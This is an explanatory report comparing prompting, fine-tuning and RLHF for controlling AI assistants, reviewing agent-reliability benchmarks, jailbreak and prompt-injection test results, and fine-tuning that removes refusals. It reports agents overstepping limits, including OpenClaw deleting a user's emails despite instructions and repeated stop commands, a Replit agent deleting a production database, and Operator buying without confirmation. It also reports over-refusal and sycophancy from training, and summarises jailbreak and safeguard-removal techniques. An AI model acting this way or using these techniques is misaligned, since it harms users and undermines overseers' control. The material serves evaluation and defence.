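*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning with steering, a newer family of methods that change the numbers a model computes internally while it runs. It tested two of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, both already trained to follow instructions. The models had to work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated requests. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. For fine-tuning, the researchers supplied 72 example replies per concept. A language model then scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it answered the request and how fluent it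 was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them gives zero.

Prompting scored 0.89 on average. LoReFT and LoRA, two forms of fine-tuning that train only a small number of extra weights, scored 0.74 and 0.62. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights scored 0.68, but the researchers had the resources to test it only on the smaller model and for 20 concepts.

Prompting's lead over LoReFT in these averages comes from the larger of the two models, where prompting scored 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. On the smaller model, both scored 0.71. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but the result fits what Askell and colleagues saw. A more capable model makes better use of a prompt, but it may learn little more from 72 examples than a smaller model does.

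OpenAI's researchers also noticed that a prompt works better after training. When they told a model to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended to follow the instruction, while plain GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood.

Steering did much worse in AxBench. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal numbers into thousands of separate features that developers can turn up or down, scored only 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this result in *Steering LLMs?*, where a better procedure for choosing and labelling the features brought the score close to LoRA's. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting, so prompting still leads.

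AxBench measures how well a method introduces a topic, such as bridges, using another language model to score the output. A company that wants its assistant to ask before sending customer data needs it to ask every time, and an average score on AxBench is little evidence that it will.

### Repeating the same task

Testers measure an agent's consistency by giving it the same task several times. Pass^k is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all k attempts. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the share on which the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. The two are equal when k is 1.

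The measure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark launched in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds AI agents. In each task the agent talks to a simulated customer, has to follow a written policy, and uses tools that change a database. A program then checks whether the database is in the right state. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o had a 61 per cent success rate on the retail tasks with a single attempt, but the rate fell to 25 per cent when all eight attempts had to succeed.

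Newer models do better. *GRADUS* (2026) gives results for τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can also act on the system. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, ThinkingBox-Bench, with 507 tasks from retail, travel, insurance, banking and consulting, and runs each of 18 models 20 times on every task. The table shows some of the scores.

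| Model | Test | Average success | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | τ-bench, retail | 61% | 25% (8 runs) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | τ²-bench | 90% | 82% (3 runs) |
| GPT-5.2 | τ²-bench | 86% | 76% (3 runs) |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | τ²-bench | 84% | 73% (3 runs) |
| Claude Opus 5 | ThinkingBox-Bench | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| Kimi-K3 | ThinkingBox-Bench | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | ThinkingBox-Bench | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 runs) |

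Scores from different tests aren't comparable, because the tasks and the number of runs differ. Within ThinkingBox-Bench, Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points in average success, but it succeeds on every run of about 2.7 times as many tasks. A company that tried each task once would see only the nine-point gap.

Claude Opus 5 must succeed at some tasks almost every time and fail often at others. If it had the same 66.5 per cent chance of success on every task, it would complete almost none of them 20 times in a row, but it did so for nearly half.

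One kind of task in ThinkingBox-Bench involves a rule similar to the e-mail assistant's. A bank employee asks for access to an internal application, and the agent must check the employee's role and any required approvals before granting it. An attempt fails if the agent grants too many privileges or changes an unrelated record, even if everything else is right. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made technically valid changes, so an employee who read only the final message could mistake them for successes.

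These scores combine several kinds of failure, such as breaking a rule, misreading the request or picking the wrong customer. A pass^20 of 47.5 per cent therefore doesn't mean that Claude Opus 5 disobeys instructions on half of all tasks.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring restraint. It groups multi-stage analytical tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, divert the work or stop. Agents' consistency depended on the correct action. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent when it should go ahead than when it should stop, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on the tasks where it should stop, meaning that it got each one right either in all three attempts or in none. On the tasks where the agent should divert the work, 11 of the 13 agents got none right in all three attempts, and the best agent got only 11 per cent right in all three. A company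 that tested an assistant mainly on e-mails it should answer would learn little about how it handles e-mails on which it should hold back.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability independently of ability. For each task they take the success rate p over repeated runs and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time gets 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails gets 1. An assistant that never asked for approval would therefore count as perfectly consistent. This scoring is reasonable because testers will find a fault that appears every time.

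They applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models released over 24 months. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only a little, and the main developers' models scored close together. The researchers exclude safety from the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still get a good average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, similarly argues for looking beyond averages because most agent failures do no harm and a few are catastrophic. It adds that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks or judge.

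Training can raise these scores. *GRADUS* describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning that averaged 89 per cent on τ²-bench, just behind Claude Opus 4.5. When a task counted only if all three runs succeeded, the gap widened, with the agent scoring 78 per cent against 82. On a second benchmark the trained agent led by 71 to 64. Li and colleagues also used their checks as a reward for reinforcement learning, and report that the resulting agents could compete with leading models on their test. In both cases the reward came from completing tasks, whereas ordinary RLHF rewards what people prefer. Both also compare different underlying models, so they don't isolate the effect of training, but they suggest that a company with a narrow, checkable task can get more from training than from further rewriting the prompt.

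### Changed wording, long rulebooks and conflicting requests

A customer may write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", and a good assistant should treat both alike. Rabanser and colleagues test this by rewording instructions and dividing the success rate after rewording by the rate before. In their review of existing safeguards, Ramnauth and colleagues describe prompting as fragile because small changes in phrasing or order can produce quite different replies, and a prompt that works in one situation can fail in a slightly different one.

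The studies behind that judgement date from 2022 to 2024, so it may be too harsh on current models. Even in 2021, Askell and colleagues found that rephrasing questions rarely confused their larger models, and they dropped rephrased questions from their tests. Formatting was more of a problem. On one test of predicting a passage's last word, changes in format affected the result much more than the 4,600-word prompt did. Rabanser and colleagues say consistency and predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) most urgently need research, which suggests that wording is now the smaller problem.

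Businesses rarely give an assistant just one rule, so it can fail often even if it rarely breaks any particular rule. The policies in ThinkingBox-Bench range from 945 words for retail to 3,684 for travel bookings, and a typical booking task takes about nine actions. A task succeeds only if every required condition holds at the end. An assistant that followed each of ten unrelated rules 98 per cent of the time would follow all ten only 82 per cent of the time.

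The work is harder still when agents have to look up the rules. In Sierra's τ-Banking test, they have to find the relevant policies in a large collection of company documents. In Sierra's published results, which included Claude Opus 4.7, the best score for a single attempt was about 37 per cent. Later models may have done better.

Sometimes a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. Developers train models to prioritise the system prompt, but this behaviour is learned, like everything else the model does with text. Some tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench test a mild form of this conflict by requiring the agent to refuse an ineligible request, but the simulated users are cooperative and keep the same goal throughout. A real customer who has been refused may complain, insist, or claim that a manager has already agreed, even when they aren't trying to attack the system.

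Agents also break instructions when nobody is pressing them to. Rabanser and colleagues mention two well-known cases. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's required confirmation.

Prompts can also become less effective over a long conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a model prompted to act as a tutor, which may start at the right level but drift towards explanations that are too advanced, or begin repeating itself. A mental-health assistant instructed to recommend professional help when a user seems at risk may fail to do so if the signs build up gradually over several messages. The instruction is still in the text, but everything written since also influences the next reply.

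### The inbox case of February 2026

In a very long session, the instruction can disappear from the text. This happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, when she used an agent called OpenClaw to tidy her email. It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox before she connected her real one. She asked it to look through this inbox too and propose what to archive or delete, and ended her instruction with "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

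The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue wrote "Do not do that" from her phone at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed its processes. Greyling's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt* reports that the agent had by then deleted or archived more than 200 messages, though she could recover some. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that all of them were deleted.

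Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was too large. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session fills the window, the agent's software replaces the older text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. In her session, the summary left out her instruction to wait for approval, so from then on the model chose its actions based on text that described a clean-up without that condition.

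Compaction doesn't explain why the agent continued after the three messages telling it to stop, since those messages were new and the summary can't have removed them. The software may not have passed them to the model until a series of commands had finished, or the model may have read them and carried on. The public accounts don't settle this. When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it said yes, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a further reply: "I violated it. You're right to be upset." Such replies are weak evidence about the cause, because the model was producing plausible text about an earlier session with her complaint in its context.

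Her weeks of testing couldn't have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction and the instruction stayed in context on every run. More runs would have improved the estimate only for small inboxes.

Greyling, who works for a company that sells agent software, concludes that a prompt can't serve as a control on what agents may do. He has a commercial reason to think so, but the case supports him for actions such as deletion. A simpler improvement is to put standing rules in the system prompt rather than in a chat message, because agent software usually keeps the system prompt when it compacts the rest of the session. Training the habit of asking into the weights would also protect it from compaction, much as context distillation does with a prompt, though other things could still cause the model not to ask. An account without permission to delete anything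 would have protected the messages in all of these cases.

### Side effects

Each method changes more than the developer intends. Over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, is a common result of safety training, and Ramnauth and colleagues call it persistent. In the running case, a customer who asks for the date of her last invoice might get a refusal because invoices contain customer data. A badly worded prompt can have the same effect, but the company can correct it the same day. If the refusals come from the supplier's RLHF, the company can only try to counteract them.

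RLHF can also encourage flattery, or sycophancy. Some raters choose replies that agree with them or praise their work. If this happens often enough, agreement earns a higher score even where it is wrong. OpenAI's researchers found other weaknesses in the InstructGPT models, which sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and failed to detect false assumptions in questions. RLHF alone also made these models worse at some language tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Strong optimisation can also reduce the variety of a model's replies, as one would expect from the mathematics of the reward.

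When both models had a prompt asking for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did no better on tests of social bias.

A fine-tuned model copies the errors in its examples as well as their tone and length. A small or narrow set of examples can also weaken abilities it doesn't cover, which is one of the practical difficulties that led Askell and colleagues to context distillation. The side effects of a prompt end when the developer removes it. But a long prompt takes up space that could hold the customer's documents, adds to the cost of every request, and may affect replies the developer never meant it to affect.

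### Which method suits which purpose?

The table shows the practical differences for a company with an assistant like the one in the e-mail example. The data figures are the amounts researchers used in the experiments above, and another task may need more or less.

| | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little to set up; a long prompt adds a cost to every request | Writing or collecting examples, and a training run | Paying raters, training a reward model and running reinforcement learning; usually the highest |
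| Data needed | None, or a few examples (Askell and colleagues used 14 conversations) | 72 replies per concept in AxBench; 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT | Rankings for 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and 31,000 more prompts for reinforcement learning |
| Speed of change | Immediate | After new examples and another training run | After new comparisons and another training run |
| Reversibility | Delete the text | Return to the earlier weights, if someone has kept them | The same, but usually only the supplier can do it |
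| Typical side effects | Less room for other text; loss of the instruction in long sessions; over-refusal if the rule is too broad | Copied errors and style; weaker performance outside the examples | Over-refusal, flattery, hedging, loss of variety |
| Who can inspect the rule | Anyone with access to the prompt | People with the examples can read them, but nobody can read the rule off the weights | People with the raters' instructions and choices can read them, but the reward model and the weights are opaque |

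The last row matters to anyone who has to answer for an assistant's behaviour. A manager or an auditor can read a system prompt in a few minutes and object to a sentence in it. Askell and colleagues count this among the advantages of prompting. RLHF leaves no such text in the model, and the closest substitute, the raters' instructions, can be misleading. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the final models. Someone who read only the second set of instructions would have misunderstood what the training rewarded. Even a system prompt shows only what the developer asked for, so finding out what the model does still requires testing.

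For most companies, prompting is the sensible place to start. It suits rules that change often, facts about the business, and instructions specific to one customer or task. If a company decides that refunds above 200 pounds need approval, it can change a line in the prompt and the rule takes effect at once. The AxBench results suggest that, with a capable model, training on a few dozen examples may work no better than prompting.

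Fine-tuning is worthwhile when the desired behaviour is stable, easier to show than to describe, and needed for a large volume of similar work, such as writing letters in a firm's house style. A company could also fine-tune a model to behave as a long, unchanging prompt instructs, which would save the cost of including that prompt in every request. The comparison of InstructGPT with FLAN and T0 suggests choosing training examples that resemble real requests, even if there are far fewer of them. A company that relies on a closed model also has to check whether the supplier still offers fine-tuning.

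RLHF suits qualities that people recognise but find hard to write down or demonstrate, such as clarity, tact or appropriate caution. It also suits behaviour that should hold across millions of different conversations, which mainly concerns companies that develop general-purpose models. If a program can check the results of a task, a firm might consider reinforcement learning with that check as the reward, as Li and colleagues did.

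To test whether the e-mail assistant follows its rule about approval, the company should run the same difficult cases many times, include sessions long enough to trigger compaction, and check which e-mails were sent instead of relying on the assistant's final message. If even one unapproved e-mail would be unacceptable, the company should also remove the assistant's permission to send.

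## How often do adversarial prompts bypass trained safeguards?

Unlike ordinary users, attackers look for the inputs a model handles worst, and they can try again after each failure. By the end of 2025, the UK government's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had examined. The effort this takes varies widely, though. In July 2026, a search through known techniques found universal jailbreaks for one leading model for about $58 each, but found none for two of its rivals.

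Most published attack success rates are for complete products. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and usually add learned filters. An attack has to get past both, so a low success rate may be due more to the filters than to the training. Only a few published figures separate the two.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems since it was set up in 2023. It tests their safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reports finding one for every system it has tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

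The testers compare two systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The stronger safeguards therefore made an attack take about 40 times as long to develop, but once found, the two attacks worked about equally well. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

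Biological misuse is one of the best-defended categories. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives attack times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content in *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies calls attack time a rough measure, and an expert who happens to try the right idea early can shorten it a lot.

The UK AI Security Institute offers two reasons for the difference. Developers may build a filter for one category only, and a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block. Customer data is harder to block because an e-mail assistant needs it all day, so the company in the running case can't assume that its rule about approval is as hard to break as a supplier's safeguards on biology. Even within a protected category, some models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

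The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, although they may understand more of what an attacker is doing. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the success rates of attacks from a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores account for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that robustness depends mainly on how much work developers put into their defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance if it understands an encoding that a weaker filter can't decode.

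### What a standard search costs

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tests how well models resist attacks that need less skill. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, such as role play, false claims of authority and encoded text, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. They tried all 1,500 on four leading models.

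The harmful requests covered five areas, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one area. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on 8 requests per area and then on 24 others, and dropped it from an area if it succeeded on fewer than half.

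| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Skill made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one area, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46 and 2 per cent. The expert's attacks did best in the areas where random attacks also did well, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

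The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its summary, FAR.AI gives the lowest cost as $24, for cyber requests to Grok. The $14,000 for the two strongest models is a statistical lower limit. If a universal jailbreak exists among the possible combinations, finding it by random search would probably cost at least that much.

An automated judge using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored how fully each reply complied, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a success only if all three scores were high enough. Timm and colleagues checked 600 replies by hand and found that the judge had counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

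The zeros are also a little less certain than they look. In biology the judge missed about a third of real successes, so an attack that really worked on 80 per cent of requests could easily have scored below the threshold. The misses can't have been spread evenly across attacks, because the same test found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. With evenly spread misses, even an attack that always worked would have scored only about 67 per cent, which is also below the threshold.

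Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He is right that the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger, since FAR.AI didn't check whether the replies were accurate or would help anyone cause harm. Still, each universal jailbreak produced detailed replies to at least 54 of 72 requests in an area. Outside experts had reviewed half of the 72 requests for harmfulness, and the other half had a plainly harmful purpose. Early research found that jailbroken models give worse answers, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss disappears as models become more capable.

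They also tested some older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but the UK AI Security Institute had already broken its safeguards before launch. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, reports that, according to OpenAI's system card (its description of the model's tests and safeguards), the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of this testing. Some took only hours to develop. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, and they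 didn't appear to make the model less skilled.

GPT-5.5 had a similar record. The Decoder reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards, whereas FAR.AI found none.

These results are compatible because FAR.AI fixed every attack in advance, whereas the institute's experts can learn from each refusal and devise new attacks. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods, which repeatedly change an attack in response to the model's replies, because they would have cost too much to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

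FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol later, in the week of July 13. OpenAI says it had reproduced the attacks the institute reported and taken measures against them, so those jailbreaks may no longer have worked. The tasks also differed, since FAR.AI scored written answers in a chat, while the institute's jailbreaks supported long sessions with tools.

The institute may also have had more information than an outside attacker. OpenAI says that for earlier tests of its biological safeguards, it gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. If the institute had similar access to GPT-5.6, its experts would have found weaknesses sooner than a criminal with the same skill.

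Experts could therefore find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone who only combined known techniques probably couldn't. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard and says that a model can pass it without being secure. OpenAI has used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and has continued testing since the launch.

### What training achieves without filters

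Neither of these testing programmes shows how well a model resists attacks when its training is the only defence. Anthropic measured this when it developed its Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters for input and output. It trained the filters on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

In research that Anthropic published in 2025, about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without added filters, and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. Training alone stopped about one attempt in seven, and the filters stopped about 95 per cent of the rest. The filters also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by about 24 per cent. In a public challenge in February 2025, four people still got past the filters on all eight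 levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. The new filters judge each reply in the context of the conversation. A lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger filter. This used about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a full-strength filter on every exchange. The system refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Some of the new filters use the main model's internal activity instead of its text. Timm and colleagues recommend such filters to other developers because they draw on the model's internal representation of what it is writing, which can make them harder to bypass with disguised text.

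OpenAI reports that, in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and GPT-6 Astra, which came out later in 2026, refused 91.5 per cent. It credits new training techniques and lists the result under the "model layer" of its safeguards, separately from the filters. The share of requests that the model didn't refuse fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, so better training can make a large difference. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that the improvement extends to longer interactions.

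The figure for Sol may also help explain why it did so well in FAR.AI's test. The model alone failed to refuse 41 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests, so the filters probably stopped many of FAR.AI's attacks. This is only an inference, because the two organisations used different attacks and OpenAI's may have been harder.

Jailbreak resistance can also decline. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

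### Attacks over several messages

Most attackers don't give up after one refusal. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker may rephrase a request, split it into parts or escalate gradually over several messages. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the company tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks.

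The attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose about ninefold, to nearly 25 per cent. For Anthropic's Claude models it rose from a few per cent to between 11 and 16 per cent, and for Gemini 3 Pro from 18 to 73 per cent. The highest multi-turn rate was 88 per cent, for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on cut that rate by more than 40 percentage points, so two companies using the same model could have very different levels of protection.

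Cisco concludes that a single-turn rate can't be used to judge how well a model resists multi-turn attacks. However, the multi-turn rate wasn't always higher. For Amazon's Nova Lite, it was about 35 percentage points lower than the single-turn rate. This is odd, because an attacker who can send several messages could begin with a single prompt that works. The two tests probably also differed in other ways, such as the requests or the styles of attack. Those differences may also explain some of the increase for the other models.

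### Prompt injection against agents

The company with the e-mail assistant faces more risk from strangers whose messages the assistant reads than from its own employees. In 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute held a public competition to attack agents. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3 per cent, got an agent to break a rule, for example by giving unauthorised access to data. But when attackers persisted, nearly all the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The comparison of capability with robustness above uses attacks from this competition.

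The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in November 2025 that success rates for prompt injection were declining. That month, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a prompt-injection test by Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded about 5 per cent of the time with one attempt, 34 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. Some of the model's defences must therefore have held up against repeated attacks, while others failed quickly.

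In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often adversarial prompts bypass AI models' safeguards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and its Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. The rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

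Google's models did best here, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had done badly in FAR.AI's test five months earlier. Gemini 4 is a newer generation, which may account for some of the difference. The two tests also measure different things, since a model can learn to ignore instructions in a web page and still comply with a harmful request from its user.

Even a 2.3 per cent rate could matter to a business, because a stranger can easily send fifteen e-mails. If the rate in the tracker carried over to real mailboxes, an attacker who targeted 1,000 companies with similar assistants would succeed against about 23 of them.

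OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to find prompt injections that work against its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist these attacks, concentrating on those that currently succeed. This should steadily reduce the success rate of the kinds of attack the attacking model can find. OpenAI still considers prompt injection, like scams on the web, unlikely ever to be fully solved.

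### Why rates from different tests can't be ranked

Gemini 4 Argon's figure is 2.3 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests. The two figures measure different things and the attackers had different opportunities, so the lower figure does not show that Gemini 4 Argon is safer.

| Test | What the figure counts | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
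| UK AI Security Institute, safeguard tests | Expert time needed to find one universal jailbreak | Keep trying and invent new attacks |
| Timm and colleagues | Attacks that work on at least 75 per cent of requests in an area, and the cost of finding one | Use 1,500 attacks fixed in advance |
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers | Share of machine-written jailbreak attempts that succeed | Send each prompt once |
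| OpenAI, cyber jailbreak tests | Share of requests the model refuses | Use attacks that OpenAI chose |
| Cisco | Share of attacks that succeed | Send one message, or continue over several |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Share of cases in which the agent is compromised | Make up to 15 attacks |

The choice of test requests can affect a safety score as much as the choice of model. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists results from HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of tests on which 1 is the best possible score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 on one of these tests, SimpleSafetyTests, and 0.65 on another, HarmBench. GPT-5 led Grok 4 by 0.08 on SimpleSafetyTests and by 0.58 on HarmBench.

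The measured success rate also depends on the judge used to score the replies. If half of a set of attacks truly succeeded, a judge with the error rates in FAR.AI's check would count about 39 per cent as successes. A judge that treated every reply without a clear refusal as a success might count well over 50 per cent of the same replies.

Published rates go out of date too. Developers block widely circulated jailbreak prompts, so a model may resist an old set of attacks and still be vulnerable to a slight variation. Timm and colleagues therefore adapted known techniques instead of copying existing prompts. Anthropic's figure of 86 per cent, on the other hand, describes a model from 2024, and its current models may resist attacks far better, even without filters.

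Comparisons are more reliable when one team tests several models with the same attacks, requests and judge. Even then, the ranking holds only for that kind of attack. In Cisco's tests, single-message attacks succeeded relatively often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but attacks over longer conversations succeeded only about 8 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among the 15 models.

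## How easily does further training remove a trained safeguard?

In published tests, a little further training removed most of a model's refusals and usually left its other abilities nearly intact. In 2023 researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 US cents. In 2026 researchers at Microsoft did it to 15 open-weight models, training each on only one prompt. Harmless training data can also weaken refusals, so a company can damage its own assistant's safeguards by accident.

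Safety training changes a model's weights, and anyone who can train the model further, on a downloaded copy or through a supplier's fine-tuning service, can change them again. The altered model then complies with harmful requests stated plainly. A jailbreak, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged, so an attacker has to use it again in every conversation.

### Ten examples, and harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, further trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got 5, the most harmful.

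| Further training | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 10 openly harmful examples | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 87.3% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | Up to 72.1% |
| A public set of ordinary instructions and answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
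| A public set of ordinary instructions and answers | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |

(The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each set of examples.)

The last two rows matter most to an honest company, because nobody designed that data to weaken refusals, yet one pass over it did. Training settings that change the weights more abruptly weakened refusals further. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a company that checked only one or two kinds of request could miss the damage.

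Both models are now old, but newer models have the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several families of models on 100 harmless examples. Models that had refused almost every harmful request then complied with up to 85.7 per cent of them, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. The safety training in these experiments was supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and a commercial model with more extensive safety training might be more resistant.

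### A single prompt

In *GRP-Obliteration*, a Microsoft paper, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how little material someone would need to remove safeguards on purpose. They used reinforcement learning to make 15 models less safe. The models came from six families and had between 7 and 20 billion weights each.

Training on a single prompt raised the share of requests that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, complied with in Sorry-Bench from 13 to 93 per cent. Sorry-Bench is a safety test covering 44 categories of harm. On four other safety tests, the model's compliance rose from about zero to between 46 and 96 per cent. The training prompt was fairly mild and didn't mention violence or illegal activity, yet the model became more compliant even in categories far removed from it. The model's scores rose on four of six tests of general ability. The largest drop was from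 0.69 to 0.59, on a test of following precise instructions.

The training used one prompt but took more than one step, so the headline slightly understates the work involved. The experiments didn't cover the largest models. In its post on the work, Microsoft (2026) says that it isn't calling today's safety training ineffective, because it reduces harmful output in many real products. That is compatible with the results, because most users of those products can't train the weights. Microsoft advises teams that adapt a model to retest its safety along with its abilities.

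### Why released weights are a special case

The developer of a hosted model can retrain it, add a learned filter or close an abuser's account. None of this affects copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

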